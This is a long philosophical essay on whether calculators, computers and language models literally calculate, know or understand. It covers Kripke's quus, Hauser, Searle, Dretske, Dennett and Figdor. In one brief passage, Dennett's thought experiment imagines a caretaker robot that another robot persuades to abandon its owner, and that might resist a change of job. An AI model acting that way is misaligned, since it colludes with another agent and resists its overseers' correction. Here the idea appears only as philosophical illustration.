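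Bennett and Hacker hold that a computer produces the results of a calculation without any calculation. Awais Aftab disagrees, holding that a calculator embodies a relation between mathematical entities, whatever its place in human life. The blog post *do computers compute? do calculators calculate?* (2022) argues against Aftab. It describes a cat standing on a calculator's keys in a dark room, and lets readers say either that the device is calculating or that it isn't. It also raises the question of how we could tell which relation the device embodies. When we press 1 + 2, we see 3. But if every state of the device stood for twice the number we assign to it, the same pulses would amount to 2 + 4 = 6, which is also correct.

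A multiplication key makes it harder to read each numeral as standing for twice its usual value. When we press 2 × 3, the calculator displays 6. On the doubled reading this means 4 × 6 = 12, which is false unless the × key stands for half the product. The workings of a device therefore rule out some combinations of readings but leave others, and people settle on the ordinary one because it is the one they use.

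### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised a similar difficulty about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

So 20 quus 30 is 50 and 56 quus 56 is 112, just as with plus. But 68 quus 57 is 5, whereas 68 plus 57 is 125. Suppose Ann has never added a number as large as 57. All her past answers fit both functions, so they don't show that she meant plus. If she says that she always meant to count two heaps together, Kripke's sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

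An ordinary calculator displays 125 for 68 + 57, so it isn't computing this version of quus. But an eight-digit calculator accepts no number above 99,999,999, and we can define another version that agrees with plus up to that limit and gives 5 whenever either number is larger. Nothing the calculator displays will distinguish this function from addition. In *Can Calculators Add?*, the philosopher Philip Goff starts with a calculator that can't handle numbers above 100. He concludes that there is no fact about whether it adds or "quadds", and that the same is true of every calculator, because each has some limit.

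Alex Popescu, who commented on the post, objects that engineers can rely on their understanding of the mechanism as well as the displayed numbers. This is a good but incomplete reply. A circuit that computed quus would need a part that compares each number with the threshold, and an ordinary adder has no such part. It adds the digits in one column, carries to the next and repeats, and with more columns it would keep producing sums. Another commenter, Will Clausen, answers that other interpretations remain however well we know the design. He could add that a real calculator with enough columns would overheat or fall apart, so when we say it "would" keep producing sums, we are already assuming an ideal adder.

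In a related argument, Kripke holds that what counts as a malfunction depends on the program the designer intended, and not on the physical object alone. Suppose that the first time Ann enters 68 + 57 on an old calculator, the left side of the display fails and only the final 5 of 125 lights up. She will say that the calculator is broken, although 5 is the answer a quus machine should give. The accidental machine had no designer, so on Kripke's view it could never malfunction, and if it could never malfunction, it could hardly be right about 25 × 20 either.

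Wittgenstein remarks in section 193 of the *Philosophical Investigations* that people talk as if a machine's future movements were already fixed in it, and forget that its parts may bend, break off or melt. Gandon argues in *Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise* that the machines in this passage are not primarily computers, and that Wittgenstein is criticizing the temptation to generalize from the machine, not the machine model itself. If so, the passage supports Kripke's point about breakdowns but doesn't show that computers can't calculate.

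Kirchhoff, in *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, denies that a physical computer can literally compute a function defined with infinitely precise real numbers, because it can only approximate such a function. An eight-digit calculator may give 0.3333333 for 1 ÷ 3, and 0.9999999 when that is multiplied by 3. But its answer to 68 + 57 is exactly right, and Ann can't write out a third in full as a decimal either.

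The quus argument is hard to use against calculators alone, because Kripke's sceptic first applies it to Ann. Anyone who uses it to show that calculators don't add has to say what settles whether Ann adds. Goff thinks it is certain that he adds rather than quadds, and concludes that mathematical thought isn't reducible to the physical functioning of a brain. That is a lot to accept in order to deny that a calculator adds. A commenter whom the others call DM thinks there is no fact about which function a person or a calculator carries out, and that people differ only in having beliefs about which one they carry out.

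A Wittgensteinian would instead point out that other people taught Ann to add and would correct her if she said 5. But if this determines what Ann means, it may also determine what the calculator computes, since the same people make it, sell it for adding and return it if it shows 5. The calculator would then add because of how people use and treat it. It doesn't follow that "adds" is a figure of speech, since a coin is literally worth a pound even though it has that value only because of what people do.

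### Hauser's syllogism

The philosopher Larry Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, calls his calculator Cal and argues as follows:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

Most people would accept each premise but reject the conclusion. The argument fails if "calculates" has one meaning in the first premise and another in the second. Hauser thinks his critics are claiming this when they say that Cal lacks consciousness, autonomy, intentionality or unity. He applies each of these requirements to people too, and rejects it if it implies that people don't think or that we can't tell whether they do.

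Some critics say that nothing really calculates unless there is something it is like to be that thing. Hauser replies that if we used consciousness to decide who thinks, each of us would have to doubt that anyone else does, and we don't seriously doubt that. This doesn't refute the critics, because what thinking consists in is a separate question from how we recognize it. A critic can hold that calculating requires consciousness, and that we have good evidence of consciousness in other people, whose brains and behaviour are like our own, but none in Cal. She still has to explain why calculating requires consciousness. A cashier who totals a column correctly while thinking about lunch is some evidence that it doesn't.

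The complaint about autonomy is that computers can only do what we tell them. Hauser asks how we know that people are any different. If we know it by introspection, each of us knows it only about ourselves, and if introspection is no guide, we don't even know that much. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) reproduces the exchange that followed Hauser's presentation of the paper in Chicago in April 1991. In that exchange, Rapaport adds that our physical make-up limits us too, and that calculators can do things nobody deliberately programmed. On many calculators, entering 3, pressing × and then pressing = repeatedly gives 9, 27 and 81, though the manual often doesn't mention it.

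However, a result that surprises the user isn't a choice by the calculator. Hauser's dilemma also leaves out the power to refrain, which we can detect without introspection, as when we see Ann put down her pencil halfway through a dull sum. But lacking this power needn't stop a calculator from literally calculating, since aeroplanes also lack it and literally fly.

Critics who appeal to intentionality, or aboutness, say that Cal's symbols mean something only to its users. Hauser thinks John Searle's version of this objection repeats the complaint about consciousness, unless somebody can name a public difference between Cal and people. Fred Dretske suggests that the difference is perception, which connects a person's word "dog" with dogs. Hauser answers that the words in Helen Keller's books meant something to her, though she could neither see nor hear. Besides, nobody perceives numbers. To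 mean numbers by numerals, someone needs at most to be able to count something, and a person cut off from all outside sensation could still count her breaths. Hauser thinks it is enough if Cal can count key presses and the repetitions of its own loops.

Rapaport denies that a mere pocket calculator can count these things. He prefers to say that Cal links the numerals on its keys and display with numbers, which he takes to be data structures in its wiring. But he concedes that these may only be more numerals. If they are, Cal links one set of signs with another, and someone could again read every sign as standing for twice the usual number. This seems the least secure of Hauser's replies.

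The appeal to unity is that a thinker needs many connected mental abilities, and Cal has at most one. Hauser imagines a laptop, Sparky, that he has programmed to add by the same procedure as Cal. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't just because Sparky can also do other things. Hauser challenges his critics to say how many further abilities are necessary, which ones, and above all why. Rapaport objects that Sparky's other functions, such as word processing, are neither mental abilities nor connected with its arithmetic, so Sparky lacks the required unity too. Rapaport is right about that, but his objection doesn't explain why calculating should require unity.

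None of this addresses the Wittgensteinian claim that Cal doesn't follow a rule or take part in a practice. Hauser comes closest when he says that Cal's procedure need only be one that he could carry out by hand, since he would then be calculating. But he would be calculating because he knows that the figures stand for numbers. Someone who swaps ones and zeros according to a list, believing he is designing a knitting pattern, goes through the same steps and may not be calculating.

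### Minimal and maximal thinking

Rapaport thought Hauser was obviously wrong until his colleagues persuaded him that Hauser was right. He explains both reactions by distinguishing two senses of "thinking". In the minimal sense, something thinks if it exercises at least one mental ability, as a person does when she adds. In the maximal sense, it must have all or most mental abilities, roughly enough to pass the Turing test by conversing as a person would. Hauser's argument is sound in the minimal sense but, Rapaport says, not very exciting. In the maximal sense, the first premise and the conclusion are both false.

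Rapaport has no doubt that Cal calculates. He considers the suggestion that the user calculates and Cal doesn't, just as one might say that an abacus calculates only together with the person who moves its beads. He answers that anything that executes an algorithm for calculating is calculating. If he followed Cal's algorithm himself, he would be calculating, so Cal is too. This won't persuade Boisseau, who thinks a tool can carry out the steps of an intellectual act without performing the act. Rapaport states the literalist's standard clearly but doesn't argue for it.

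The standard also makes it hard to say how little a device can do and still count as a calculator. Rapaport imagines MiniCal, which can add only 2 and 3, and a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other, an example he says people attribute to Dijkstra. He suspects that the boundary lies between physical devices that execute programs and static things such as books of tables. That would exclude the cardboard, but MiniCal is less clear, since a single switch that lights up a 5 would do the same job.

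In his rejoinder, "The Sense of 'Thinking'", Hauser denies that the minimal conclusion is unexciting, since Searle and Dretske reject even the claim that Cal has one mental ability when they say that pocket calculators don't really add. He also denies that "thinks" has two senses. If thinking in the sense that people do required being able to pass the Turing test, his cat Mary Jane would not think in that sense, although she knows where her food bowl is and often wants to go out. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass, but both contain water in the same sense. Rapaport himself says that thinking comes in degrees, which fits one sense better than two.

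The comparison with water works only if mental abilities can exist in isolation, as a small quantity of water can, and critics who appeal to unity doubt that they can. The example of the cat doesn't help much either, because a cat's knowledge of where the bowl is belongs together with wanting to eat from it, seeing, smelling and remembering, while nothing similar accompanies Cal's arithmetic.

Hauser ends by appealing to Occam's razor. Those who claim that a word is ambiguous have to prove it, because one shouldn't multiply meanings beyond necessity. He takes the wording from Searle, one of his main opponents. Paul Grice called the same principle Modified Occam's Razor and worded it "Senses are not to be multiplied beyond necessity". If one sense of a word, together with ordinary facts about conversation, explains how people use it, we have no reason to posit another.

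Grice's principle can explain the resistance to Hauser's conclusion better than Hauser does. Saying "Ann owns a vehicle" is misleading if Ann owns only a scooter, but "vehicle" doesn't have a special sense that excludes scooters. "Cal thinks" may be true and misleading in the same way, because it suggests far more than an ability to add. *Modified occam's razor* (2005) defends the principle by appealing to how people learn the meanings of words, but notes that arguments from simplicity are notoriously problematic and that this use of them faces numerous objections.

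Even if Grice's principle is correct, it supports Hauser only against people who, like Rapaport, posit an extra sense. Someone who thinks "calculates" has a single sense, true of people and false of calculators, posits no more senses than Hauser does. The principle limits how many senses a word has but doesn't determine what the word is true of. A defender of metonymy can also accept the principle, because speakers can use a word metonymically without giving it another sense.

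### The user who cannot add

Rapaport mentions a case that is difficult for everyone. Suppose he had never learned to add, but someone had told him how to use a calculator. He thinks he would be adding by pressing the keys, yet he could also say that he didn't know how to add. He wonders whether it would be better to say only that an adding process is going on.

Suppose such a user, Ben, works in a shop. He presses the keys that look like the figures on one price ticket, then "+", then those that look like the figures on another, then "=", and copies the display onto the bill. The tickets read 68 and 57, and he writes 125, but he would have written 135 if the display had shown that.

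If Ben adds, then adding doesn't require understanding numbers. A literalist can accept this, but a defender of metonymy who accepts it can no longer say that the calculator fails to add because it doesn't understand numbers. She might reply that Ben, unlike the calculator, follows instructions and can make mistakes in following them. But his instructions are about matching and copying shapes, and he would follow them equally well if somebody had rewired the "+" key to multiply.

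She has a better reason to deny that Ben adds. In the same part of the *Remarks*, Wittgenstein imagines people who know nothing about calculation but find calculating machines in nature. They can't open the cases, and they use the machines much as we use calculation. He says that for these people, handling the machines is a kind of experiment. Ben is in a similar position, since he presses "=" to find out what will appear, as a chemist dips litmus paper into a solution. For Ann, 68 and 57 must make 125, and if the display showed 135 she would conclude that something had gone wrong.

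The literalist's simplest answer is that the calculator adds and Ben has it do so, as people have a machine wash their shirts. This answer runs into difficulty if the calculator breaks and the shop's owner gives Ben an abacus, with rules for moving the beads. Ben now carries out the steps himself but understands no more than before. By Rapaport's standard, he has started to add simply because he is executing the algorithm. A literalist can accept this and point out that children often add by rote. Others will take it as a sign that the standard is too low.

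Someone who denies that either Ben or the calculator adds has to find another person who does, or say that nobody does. The owner can add, but she was at lunch. The engineer who designed the circuit never considered 68 and 57. The more consistent answer would be that nobody added and the right total got onto the bill without anyone working it out, which is what Bennett and Hacker say about computers in general. But then "The calculator added 68 and 57" can't transfer Ben's adding to his tool, because Ben didn't add. A defender of metonymy would again have to appeal to a possible person, this time one who can add.

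The case also shows that adding differs from knowing. Ben can know that the customer owes 125 pence without adding anything, if the calculator is reliable and the owner has told him that the display shows what the customer owes in pence. If the literalist is right, the calculator adds without knowing what anyone owes.

Suppose Ben later learns arithmetic, sees his calculator display 135 for 68 + 57, and says that it can't be right. Both sides will agree that Ben can now add, although his calculator works the same way as the one he used before his lessons. The defender of metonymy will say that he has started to do something the calculator never did. The literalist will say that he has learned to do for himself what the calculator was already doing, and to tell when its answer is wrong.

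## Whether a machine's meanings are borrowed from its users

When Ben's calculator displays 125, the figures stand for what a customer owes because the shop's owner and her customers read them that way. If all the symbols in a machine get their meaning from people in this way, a defender of metonymy can explain why machines don't literally know or calculate. The machine only holds the marks, while the people who use them as symbols do the knowing and calculating.

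Ann's belief that the rent is due on Friday is about the rent. If it is about the rent without anybody having to read it or use it as a sign, it has original intentionality, which some philosophers call intrinsic. A note on her fridge saying "Rent due Friday" has derived intentionality, because the ink marks are about the rent only because people write and read English. A biochemistry textbook attributes as-if intentionality to an enzyme when it describes the enzyme as correcting its own errors. The description treats the enzyme as if it had aims, although the enzyme has no thoughts about errors and nobody uses it as a sign of anything.

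As-if intentionality isn't aboutness at all, whereas derived intentionality is real. A note can literally mean that the rent is due on Friday. So even if all of a machine's meanings are derived, some sentences about them could still be literally true. The metonymic reading needs the further premise that predicates such as "knows" and "calculates" require original intentionality in their subject. This is plausible for "knows", since the note is about the rent but doesn't know that the rent is due. It is less obvious for "calculates".

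### The door and the Chinese room

In the 1980 article that introduced his Chinese room argument, Searle observes that people say an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell, and that an adding machine knows how to add and subtract but not how to divide. He thinks these remarks prove nothing about the machines. In his view, our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we find it natural to talk about them as if they shared our knowledge.

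Searle calls these attributions metaphorical, but by the usual distinction between metaphor and metonymy, his explanation makes them metonymic. He explains them by the door's connection with the people whose purposes it serves, not by any likeness between the door and a doorman.

The Chinese room extends this treatment to machines that seem to converse. Searle imagines himself in a room, following English instructions for answering Chinese questions with Chinese characters. The people outside receive sensible answers, but he is only matching shapes and doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running the same program does no more than he does, so running the program can't be enough for understanding. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, sets out a later version as a short derivation: programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone isn't sufficient for content, so programs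 aren't sufficient for minds.

Hauser thinks the derivation fails. He also points out that its conclusion, that having a program isn't the same as having a mind, is narrower than people suppose, because it leaves open whether any computer thinks. Searle adds that brains cause minds, so anything else that causes a mind must have powers at least equal to a brain's. Hauser replies that dynamite causes deaths, as atomic bombs do, but lacks most of an atomic bomb's powers. If "equal powers" means only the power to produce a mind, someone who says computers lack it is assuming what he set out to prove.

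### Who reads the noughts and ones

Searle's Chinese room argument assumed that a computer really manipulates symbols. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle 1990) drops that assumption. On Turing's definition, a computing machine performs operations such as changing a 0 into a 1, but there are no 0s or 1s physically inside a computer. There may be two voltage levels, and we decide which level counts as which digit. An elaborate arrangement of cats, mice and cheese could also serve as a computer. Searle concludes that a physical state is a symbol only relative to someone who treats it as one. He says that by the textbook definition, even the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's structure.

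Searle accepts that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, such as one requiring the right causal relations between successive states. A calculator would meet this requirement, because different keys would have produced a different figure. But he thinks the deeper problem would remain. An object found in nature might be shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only relative to people who use or regard it as one. Similarly, we might discover that events in a brain follow the pattern of a program, but that alone wouldn't make them a computation.

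Searle aims the argument at people who say that the brain is a computer, and asks them who the brain's user is supposed to be. He sees no such problem for ordinary computers, where "each user is the homunculus", the little man who reads the symbols. So ordinary computers do compute, relative to their users. The comparison with chairs suggests that they literally compute, since a chair is literally a chair, even though it is one only because of what people do with it.

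Searle helps the defender of metonymy more when he compares a person and a machine going through the same long division. The person consciously follows the rules, which explains what she writes down. The machine, in his view, isn't literally following any rules, since its designers only made it behave as if it were. But this contrast now depends on consciousness rather than on the observer. A literalist who thinks reliable steps are enough for calculating will reject the demand for consciousness, as he did when Hauser's critics made it.

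### What Dretske thinks is missing

Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, distinguishes what agents do with instruments from what the instruments themselves do. This is very close to Boisseau's view of machines as tools. Dretske grants that the instrument does something, but he denies that a computer does arithmetic. In his view, it manipulates electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings. If people had assigned different meanings, the impulses would have gone through the same circuits in the same order, so the meanings seem to play no part in what the machine does.

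Dretske (1985), in *Machines and the mental*, says that even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential to being a rational agent, because they manipulate symbols of a sort without any access to what the symbols represent. He lacks many skills and kinds of knowledge himself, he remarks, but nothing essential in this sense. Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, a reply to both Searle and Dretske, quotes the requirement that Dretske thinks computers fail: to understand what a system is doing with its symbols, we have to know "what they mean to the system performing the operations".

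Dretske looks for this kind of meaning in the causal connection between a sign and the thing it signifies. Certain bacteria contain something that indicates magnetic north, which lets them steer away from toxic water near the surface. Nobody assigned it that meaning. If it stopped indicating north, the bacteria would die, so the connection matters to them however anyone else interprets it.

A causal connection alone isn't enough for meaning, because it leaves no room for error. A doorbell's ring normally indicates that somebody is pressing the button. If a short circuit sets the bell off, the ring indicates only the fault; it doesn't falsely indicate a visitor. Beliefs, however, can be false. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, quotes Dretske's claim that only a system that can get things wrong has, in its power to get them right, "something approximating meaning".

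A sign can be wrong if it has a function, because there is then something it is supposed to indicate even when it fails. The doorbell has a function because people install doorbells to announce visitors. But if people assign the function, the meaning is still borrowed from them, so Dretske needs functions that arise in some other way. He thinks learning can provide them.

Suppose a warehouse robot has a sensor that its makers gave no particular job. After slipping several times, the robot starts to slow down whenever the sensor enters a state that has gone with wet floors in the past. That connection now explains why the robot slows down, though no engineer decided that the state should mean "wet floor here". Dretske told Dennett in correspondence that an artifact could in principle acquire original intentionality, but couldn't have it when it was first made. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning,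 Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, describes indicator semantics as an attempt to show how a physical thing could have meaning that isn't derived.

A machine with the right history could therefore meet Dretske's condition. Searle holds that running a program is never enough, though he allows that an artifact might have a mind if it duplicated the relevant powers of the brain. A pocket calculator meets neither condition, since it never learns anything and lacks those powers. But Hauser objected to Dretske that nobody perceives numbers, and if that is right, it is hard to say what causal connection gives Ann's numerals their meaning either.

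The philosopher Jerry Fodor also pointed out that nothing marks the end of the learning period. This is a difficulty because, on Dretske's theory, a state can be mistaken only after learning has fixed its meaning. If the robot slows down on spilt oil, it may have mistaken the oil for water, or the state may still be acquiring the meaning "slippery".

On this theory, the states an animal is born with also have no meaning. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest, and it surely hasn't learned what this achieves. Dretske accepts this and denies that there are innate beliefs. Dennett replies that if trial and error during one life can give a state its meaning, trial and error over many generations should be able to as well.

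### Explaining an unfamiliar calculator

The philosopher Eric Dietrich rejects Searle and Dretske's shared assumption that a computer handles symbols by their form alone and people supply the meaning. In *Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology*, he imagines that we have to work out how an unfamiliar calculator operates. Entering 2 + 2 does nothing, but 2 2 + gives 4. Entering 1 2 3 4 + gives 7, the sum of only the last two numbers, and 1 2 + 3 + 4 + gives 10.

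We can explain all of this by supposing that the calculator keeps its numbers in a stack. Each new number goes on top, and each operation takes the top two numbers off and puts the result back. After we enter 1 2 3 4, pressing "+" removes the 4 and the 3 and leaves a 7 on top, with the 2 and the 1 underneath.

This explanation treats some of the calculator's states as representing numbers. Without that interpretation, we could list the changes in voltage, but we couldn't say that the machine adds, or recognise when it goes wrong. Dietrich gives the example of a telephone receiver that turns every "hello" into "goodbye". The receiver may behave regularly, and only someone who takes the signals to stand for words can tell that it is faulty. He concludes that we can't understand computers at all unless we ascribe content to their states.

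Dietrich is convincing about what an explanation requires, but we also can't understand the note on Ann's fridge without ascribing content to it, and that content is derived. He also acknowledges that we start by assuming the calculator adds because people in our culture use calculators for adding. Searle could accept the whole account of the stack and say that it describes how users interpret the machine.

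*Computationalism* sets a stricter standard for such interpretations. According to Dietrich, a device that calculates products by repeated addition multiplies, but one that looks them up in a stored table doesn't, because somebody had to work them out first. This seems to exclude Searle's wall, because its molecules don't carry out a procedure that would work for new numbers. But Dietrich admits it isn't clear how to avoid saying that an object dropped into water computes Archimedes' principle. He also accepts that states with content are almost everywhere, even in thermostats. If so, having such states can't be enough for knowledge unless thermostats also know things.

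Dietrich's other argument is meant to show that some symbols mean something to the machine itself. In the programming language Lisp, the expression (+ x 1) adds 1 to the value of x. If that value is 6, the machine has to look up the 6 before it can continue. So what the machine does depends on x standing for something, whatever we think about it. Dietrich adds that, for the machine, x stands for the numeral "6", not the number six.

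The man in the Chinese room could also look up values. His instructions might tell him to find a character in a list and replace it with the one beside it, and he would understand no more Chinese than before. Looking up a value connects one symbol to another, but Dretske was asking for a connection between symbols and the things they stand for.

Dietrich thinks that people who ask for more are really asking for consciousness or a sense of self. He also argues that if a system had to understand its own symbols by means of further symbols, it would have to understand those too, and so on without end. This regress would be as much a problem for people as for computers. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks understanding means reading one's own inner symbols, but Dretske required only that the symbols' meaning matter to the system. Dietrich grants that computers aren't conscious and that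 today's may not understand anything. The content he finds in them is therefore not enough to make "The machine understands" literally true.

### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett doubts that original intentionality exists. He considers a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine's coin tester into a state, Q, that we can describe as meaning "quarter here now". Some metal slugs also put it into Q, and we then say that it has made a mistake. But nothing in the mechanism makes it a quarter detector that misidentifies slugs rather than a quarter-or-slug detector that is always right. Which it is depends only on the intentions of the people who design, own and use it.

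Suppose somebody ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as quarters, and an ordinary vending machine can't tell the two coins apart. If the local soft-drink company picked the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, Q now means "quarter-balboa here now" and an American quarter counts as a slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. If the machine reached Panama by accident and nobody has yet given it a use, its first response to a quarter-balboa means nothing.

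Searle, Dretske and Fodor can accept all this, because they think the coin tester has only derived intentionality. They disagree with Dennett when he applies the same rules to people. He imagines that someone takes a man called Jones to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses, and Jones sees one. Either Jones mistakenly believes he is seeing a horse, or he correctly believes he is seeing a schmorse. Believers in original intentionality think there must be a fact about which belief he has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett, who interprets people and machines alike by what he calls the intentional stance, thinks there is no deeper fact if two interpretations fit Jones equally well.

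Dennett supports this with a story about a person who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to look after her. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans for four centuries, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon her. If every artifact has only derived intentionality, the robot's plans are about things only because of her purposes. The biologist Richard Dawkins describes human beings as survival machines that evolved to preserve their genes. Dennett concludes that our intentionality is derived in the same way as the robot's, and that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper.

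Ann's note gets its meaning from what Ann means by it, but natural selection has no thoughts to pass on, so it seems a strange source of meaning. Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but replies that it still favours features for reasons that nobody has in mind. Hearts evolved because they circulate the blood, not because of the rhythm of their beating, so we can say what hearts are for and when one is failing.

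This is a good reason to think that things can have functions nobody intended, but it doesn't show that Ann's thoughts are derived in the same way as her note. The note would mean something else if English speakers used its words differently, but nobody has to read Ann's thoughts for them to be about the rent. Her capacity to think goes back to natural selection, which doesn't use her the way she uses the note.

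Suppose a bank sends Ann to Panama in place of the machine to collect quarter-balboas, but lets her think she is still in the United States. If she picks up a quarter-balboa without looking closely and takes it for a quarter, she is mistaken, whatever the bank's plans for her are. Unlike Ann, the coin tester has no opinion of its own that could conflict with its owner's plans.

Dennett could answer that Ann has memories and many other beliefs, which the coin tester lacks, and that a sufficiently complex machine would have them too. The sleeper's robot might resist a change of job just as Ann does. That is a good answer, but it is a reason to distinguish the robot from the coin tester, whose meanings still depend entirely on what people want it for.

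If Dennett is right that all intentionality is derived, the user's meanings are derived too, so defenders of metonymy can't cite derived meaning as the reason the user knows something and the tool doesn't. A better reason would be that the tool's meanings depend on how somebody uses it now, while the user's don't. This reason is better even if Dennett is wrong, since people who get their meanings from others can still know things. Ann learned her numerals and multiplication from teachers, and she still knows that 17 times 23 is 391.

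Under the revised distinction, the pocket calculator and the coin tester count as tools, as the metonymic reading requires, but some machines do not. Suppose the warehouse sells its robot to a firm that thinks the sensor detects dust. On Dretske's account, if the robot then slows down on a dry, dusty floor, it is giving a false alarm about water, whatever its new owners think. This may not be enough for it to *know* when a floor is wet, but anyone who denies that it knows needs a reason other than that its meanings belong to its users.

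## The case for taking the attributions literally

Even if the warehouse robot's meanings don't depend on its users, a literalist needs a positive reason to think that cognitive predicates are true of machines. The oldest reason is that there may be nothing more to having a belief than behaving, reliably and in detail, as a believer would.

### Thermostats and chess computers

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that even a thermostat can have beliefs, though only about whether the room is too cold, too hot or all right. On his account, the thermostat signals the furnace when it believes the room is too cold, and its goal is for the room to be all right.

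McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. A thermostat is easy to understand without mentioning its beliefs. He thought such descriptions help most with things whose structure we know little about.

Searle replied in his Chinese room article that a theory of the mind should distinguish minds from thermostats. The thermostat has the same problem as the coin tester in Panama. If Ann uses it to control the heater in a fish tank, the state that meant "the room is too cold" must now mean "the water is too cold".

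Dennett accepts this point in *True Believers* (1981), and imagines giving the thermostat more ways to detect that the house is cold, such as watching whether people shiver, and more ways to warm it, such as ordering fuel. The more we add, the fewer places we could move the thermostat to without disrupting its behaviour, and the more reason we have to say that its states are about this house. Dennett sees no stage at which real beliefs suddenly appear.

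Dennett's general account rests on a way of predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits, or from its program. In practice she assumes that it wants to win and can see where the pieces are, so she expects it to take an undefended queen. Dennett holds that to have beliefs is to be something whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance, though many people take the stance to mean only treating the machine *as if* it had beliefs. On his account, "The computer thinks I'm going to castle" can be literally true.

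Dennett's view gives much more support to "The chess computer thinks" than to "The calculator knows", because it favours attributing beliefs and desires where this helps us predict behaviour. We could credit a lectern, to use his example, with believing that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wanting to stay there. Dennett answers that we gain no predictions from this, since we already knew that the lectern would stay put. Attributing beliefs to a pocket calculator adds little more. We can say that it wants to give the right product and believes that this is 391, but anyone who knows that it multiplies will expect 391 without thinking about its wants.

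The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that makes Dennett's view hard to accept as a definition of belief. Programmers list every sensible conversation of up to an hour, and the machine finds the conversation so far in the list and gives the next line. It would be as predictable as any believer, but it only looks things up. Dennett can reply that nobody could build it because the list would be far too long. But if having beliefs consists only in being predictable in this way, the machine would have beliefs if it existed. Anyone who denies this must add a requirement about what goes on inside the machine, and predictability is then only evidence of belief.

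### One model for people and flies

Figdor relies on scientific practice rather than on prediction by ordinary people. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), she gives particular weight to cases where scientists extend a mathematical model of a human capacity to other organisms.

Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to explain how people make quick choices, for example about whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. Evidence for one answer over the other builds up in small, noisy steps:

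x(t + 1) = x(t) + v + noise

Here x is the balance of evidence and v is the average amount it changes at each step. The person answers "right" when x reaches an upper limit and "left" when it reaches a lower one. If the dots are hard to read, v is close to zero, so x takes longer to reach a limit and noise more often carries it to the wrong one. The model therefore predicts slower answers and more mistakes.

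DasGupta, Ferreira and Miesenböck found the same pattern in flies in *FoxP influences the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision in Drosophila* (2014). They trained fruit flies to avoid one concentration of an odour and then made them choose between two concentrations. The more alike these were, the longer the flies took and the more often they chose wrongly. Figdor takes the fact that one model fits both species as evidence that "decides" refers to the same capacity in both.

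She thinks the rival readings don't fit this practice. Readers usually look for a metaphor when a word's literal meaning is plainly out of place, but in a paper on flies, the literal meaning of "decides" seems out of place only to someone who already assumes that flies can't decide. On the technical reading, "decides" has a separate meaning for flies, which makes it hard to see why a result about flies' decisions should bear on human ones, as researchers think it does.

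She responds to Hacker's charge of nonsense by arguing that he treats human behaviour as a permanent standard for psychological verbs. People adopted that standard when human beings were the only subjects they knew well, and scientists can revise it as they learn more about what deciding is. Like Dennett, she counts neuroscientists' usage as evidence about what makes sense, but she adds that a model that fits the data could replace the human standard.

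But one equation can describe very different things. The equation for a weight bouncing on a spring also describes the current in a circuit with a coil and a capacitor, which oscillates but doesn't bounce. Likewise, the flies may share with people only the accumulation of noisy evidence up to a limit, which may be only part of deciding. Figdor could answer that the drift-diffusion model was a theory of deciding from the start, whereas nobody offered the spring equation as a theory of bouncing in particular. That answer depends on how well the model describes deciding, and the model leaves out reasons, which a jury weighs when deciding on a verdict.

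Figdor writes mainly about organisms, but her argument also applies to some machines. Neuroscientists describe certain neurons as predicting rewards because their firing fits a learning rule that computer scientists had already written into programs. If fitting the rule is good evidence that neurons literally predict, it seems to be equally good evidence that a program running the rule literally predicts. The argument gives less support to "The calculator knows the product", because no successful model of human knowledge applies to pocket calculators.

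### Believing what people say until there is a reason not to

Ordinary users of chat assistants have no model in mind when they say that an assistant understood them. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that we should still accept such attributions until someone finds a good reason to reject them. They borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. If we had exchanged letters with someone all our lives, we could infer that he had a mind without ever seeing him, and it would be arbitrary to change our view just because he turned out to be a machine.

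The fragility of a machine's success might be a good reason to reject the attribution. A pupil who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on anyone else's probably hasn't learned arithmetic. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that similar failures can count against a language model, but they warn that some have other explanations. Chat assistants have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". A language model receives the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" instead of letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. People also make predictable mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

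Another common reason for denying that language models understand is that they "only predict the next word", but this excludes understanding only if the two explanations can't both be true. A physiologist can explain why Ann reached for her umbrella by describing her nerves and muscles, and it may still be true that she reached for it because she believed it was raining. Predicting the next word also involves many different tasks. For example, a model may have to do some logic to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". And since next-word prediction explains whatever the model writes, right or wrong, we can't use it to predict what the model will get right. If we say that the model can work out what people believe, we can expect it to succeed on new tests of that ability.

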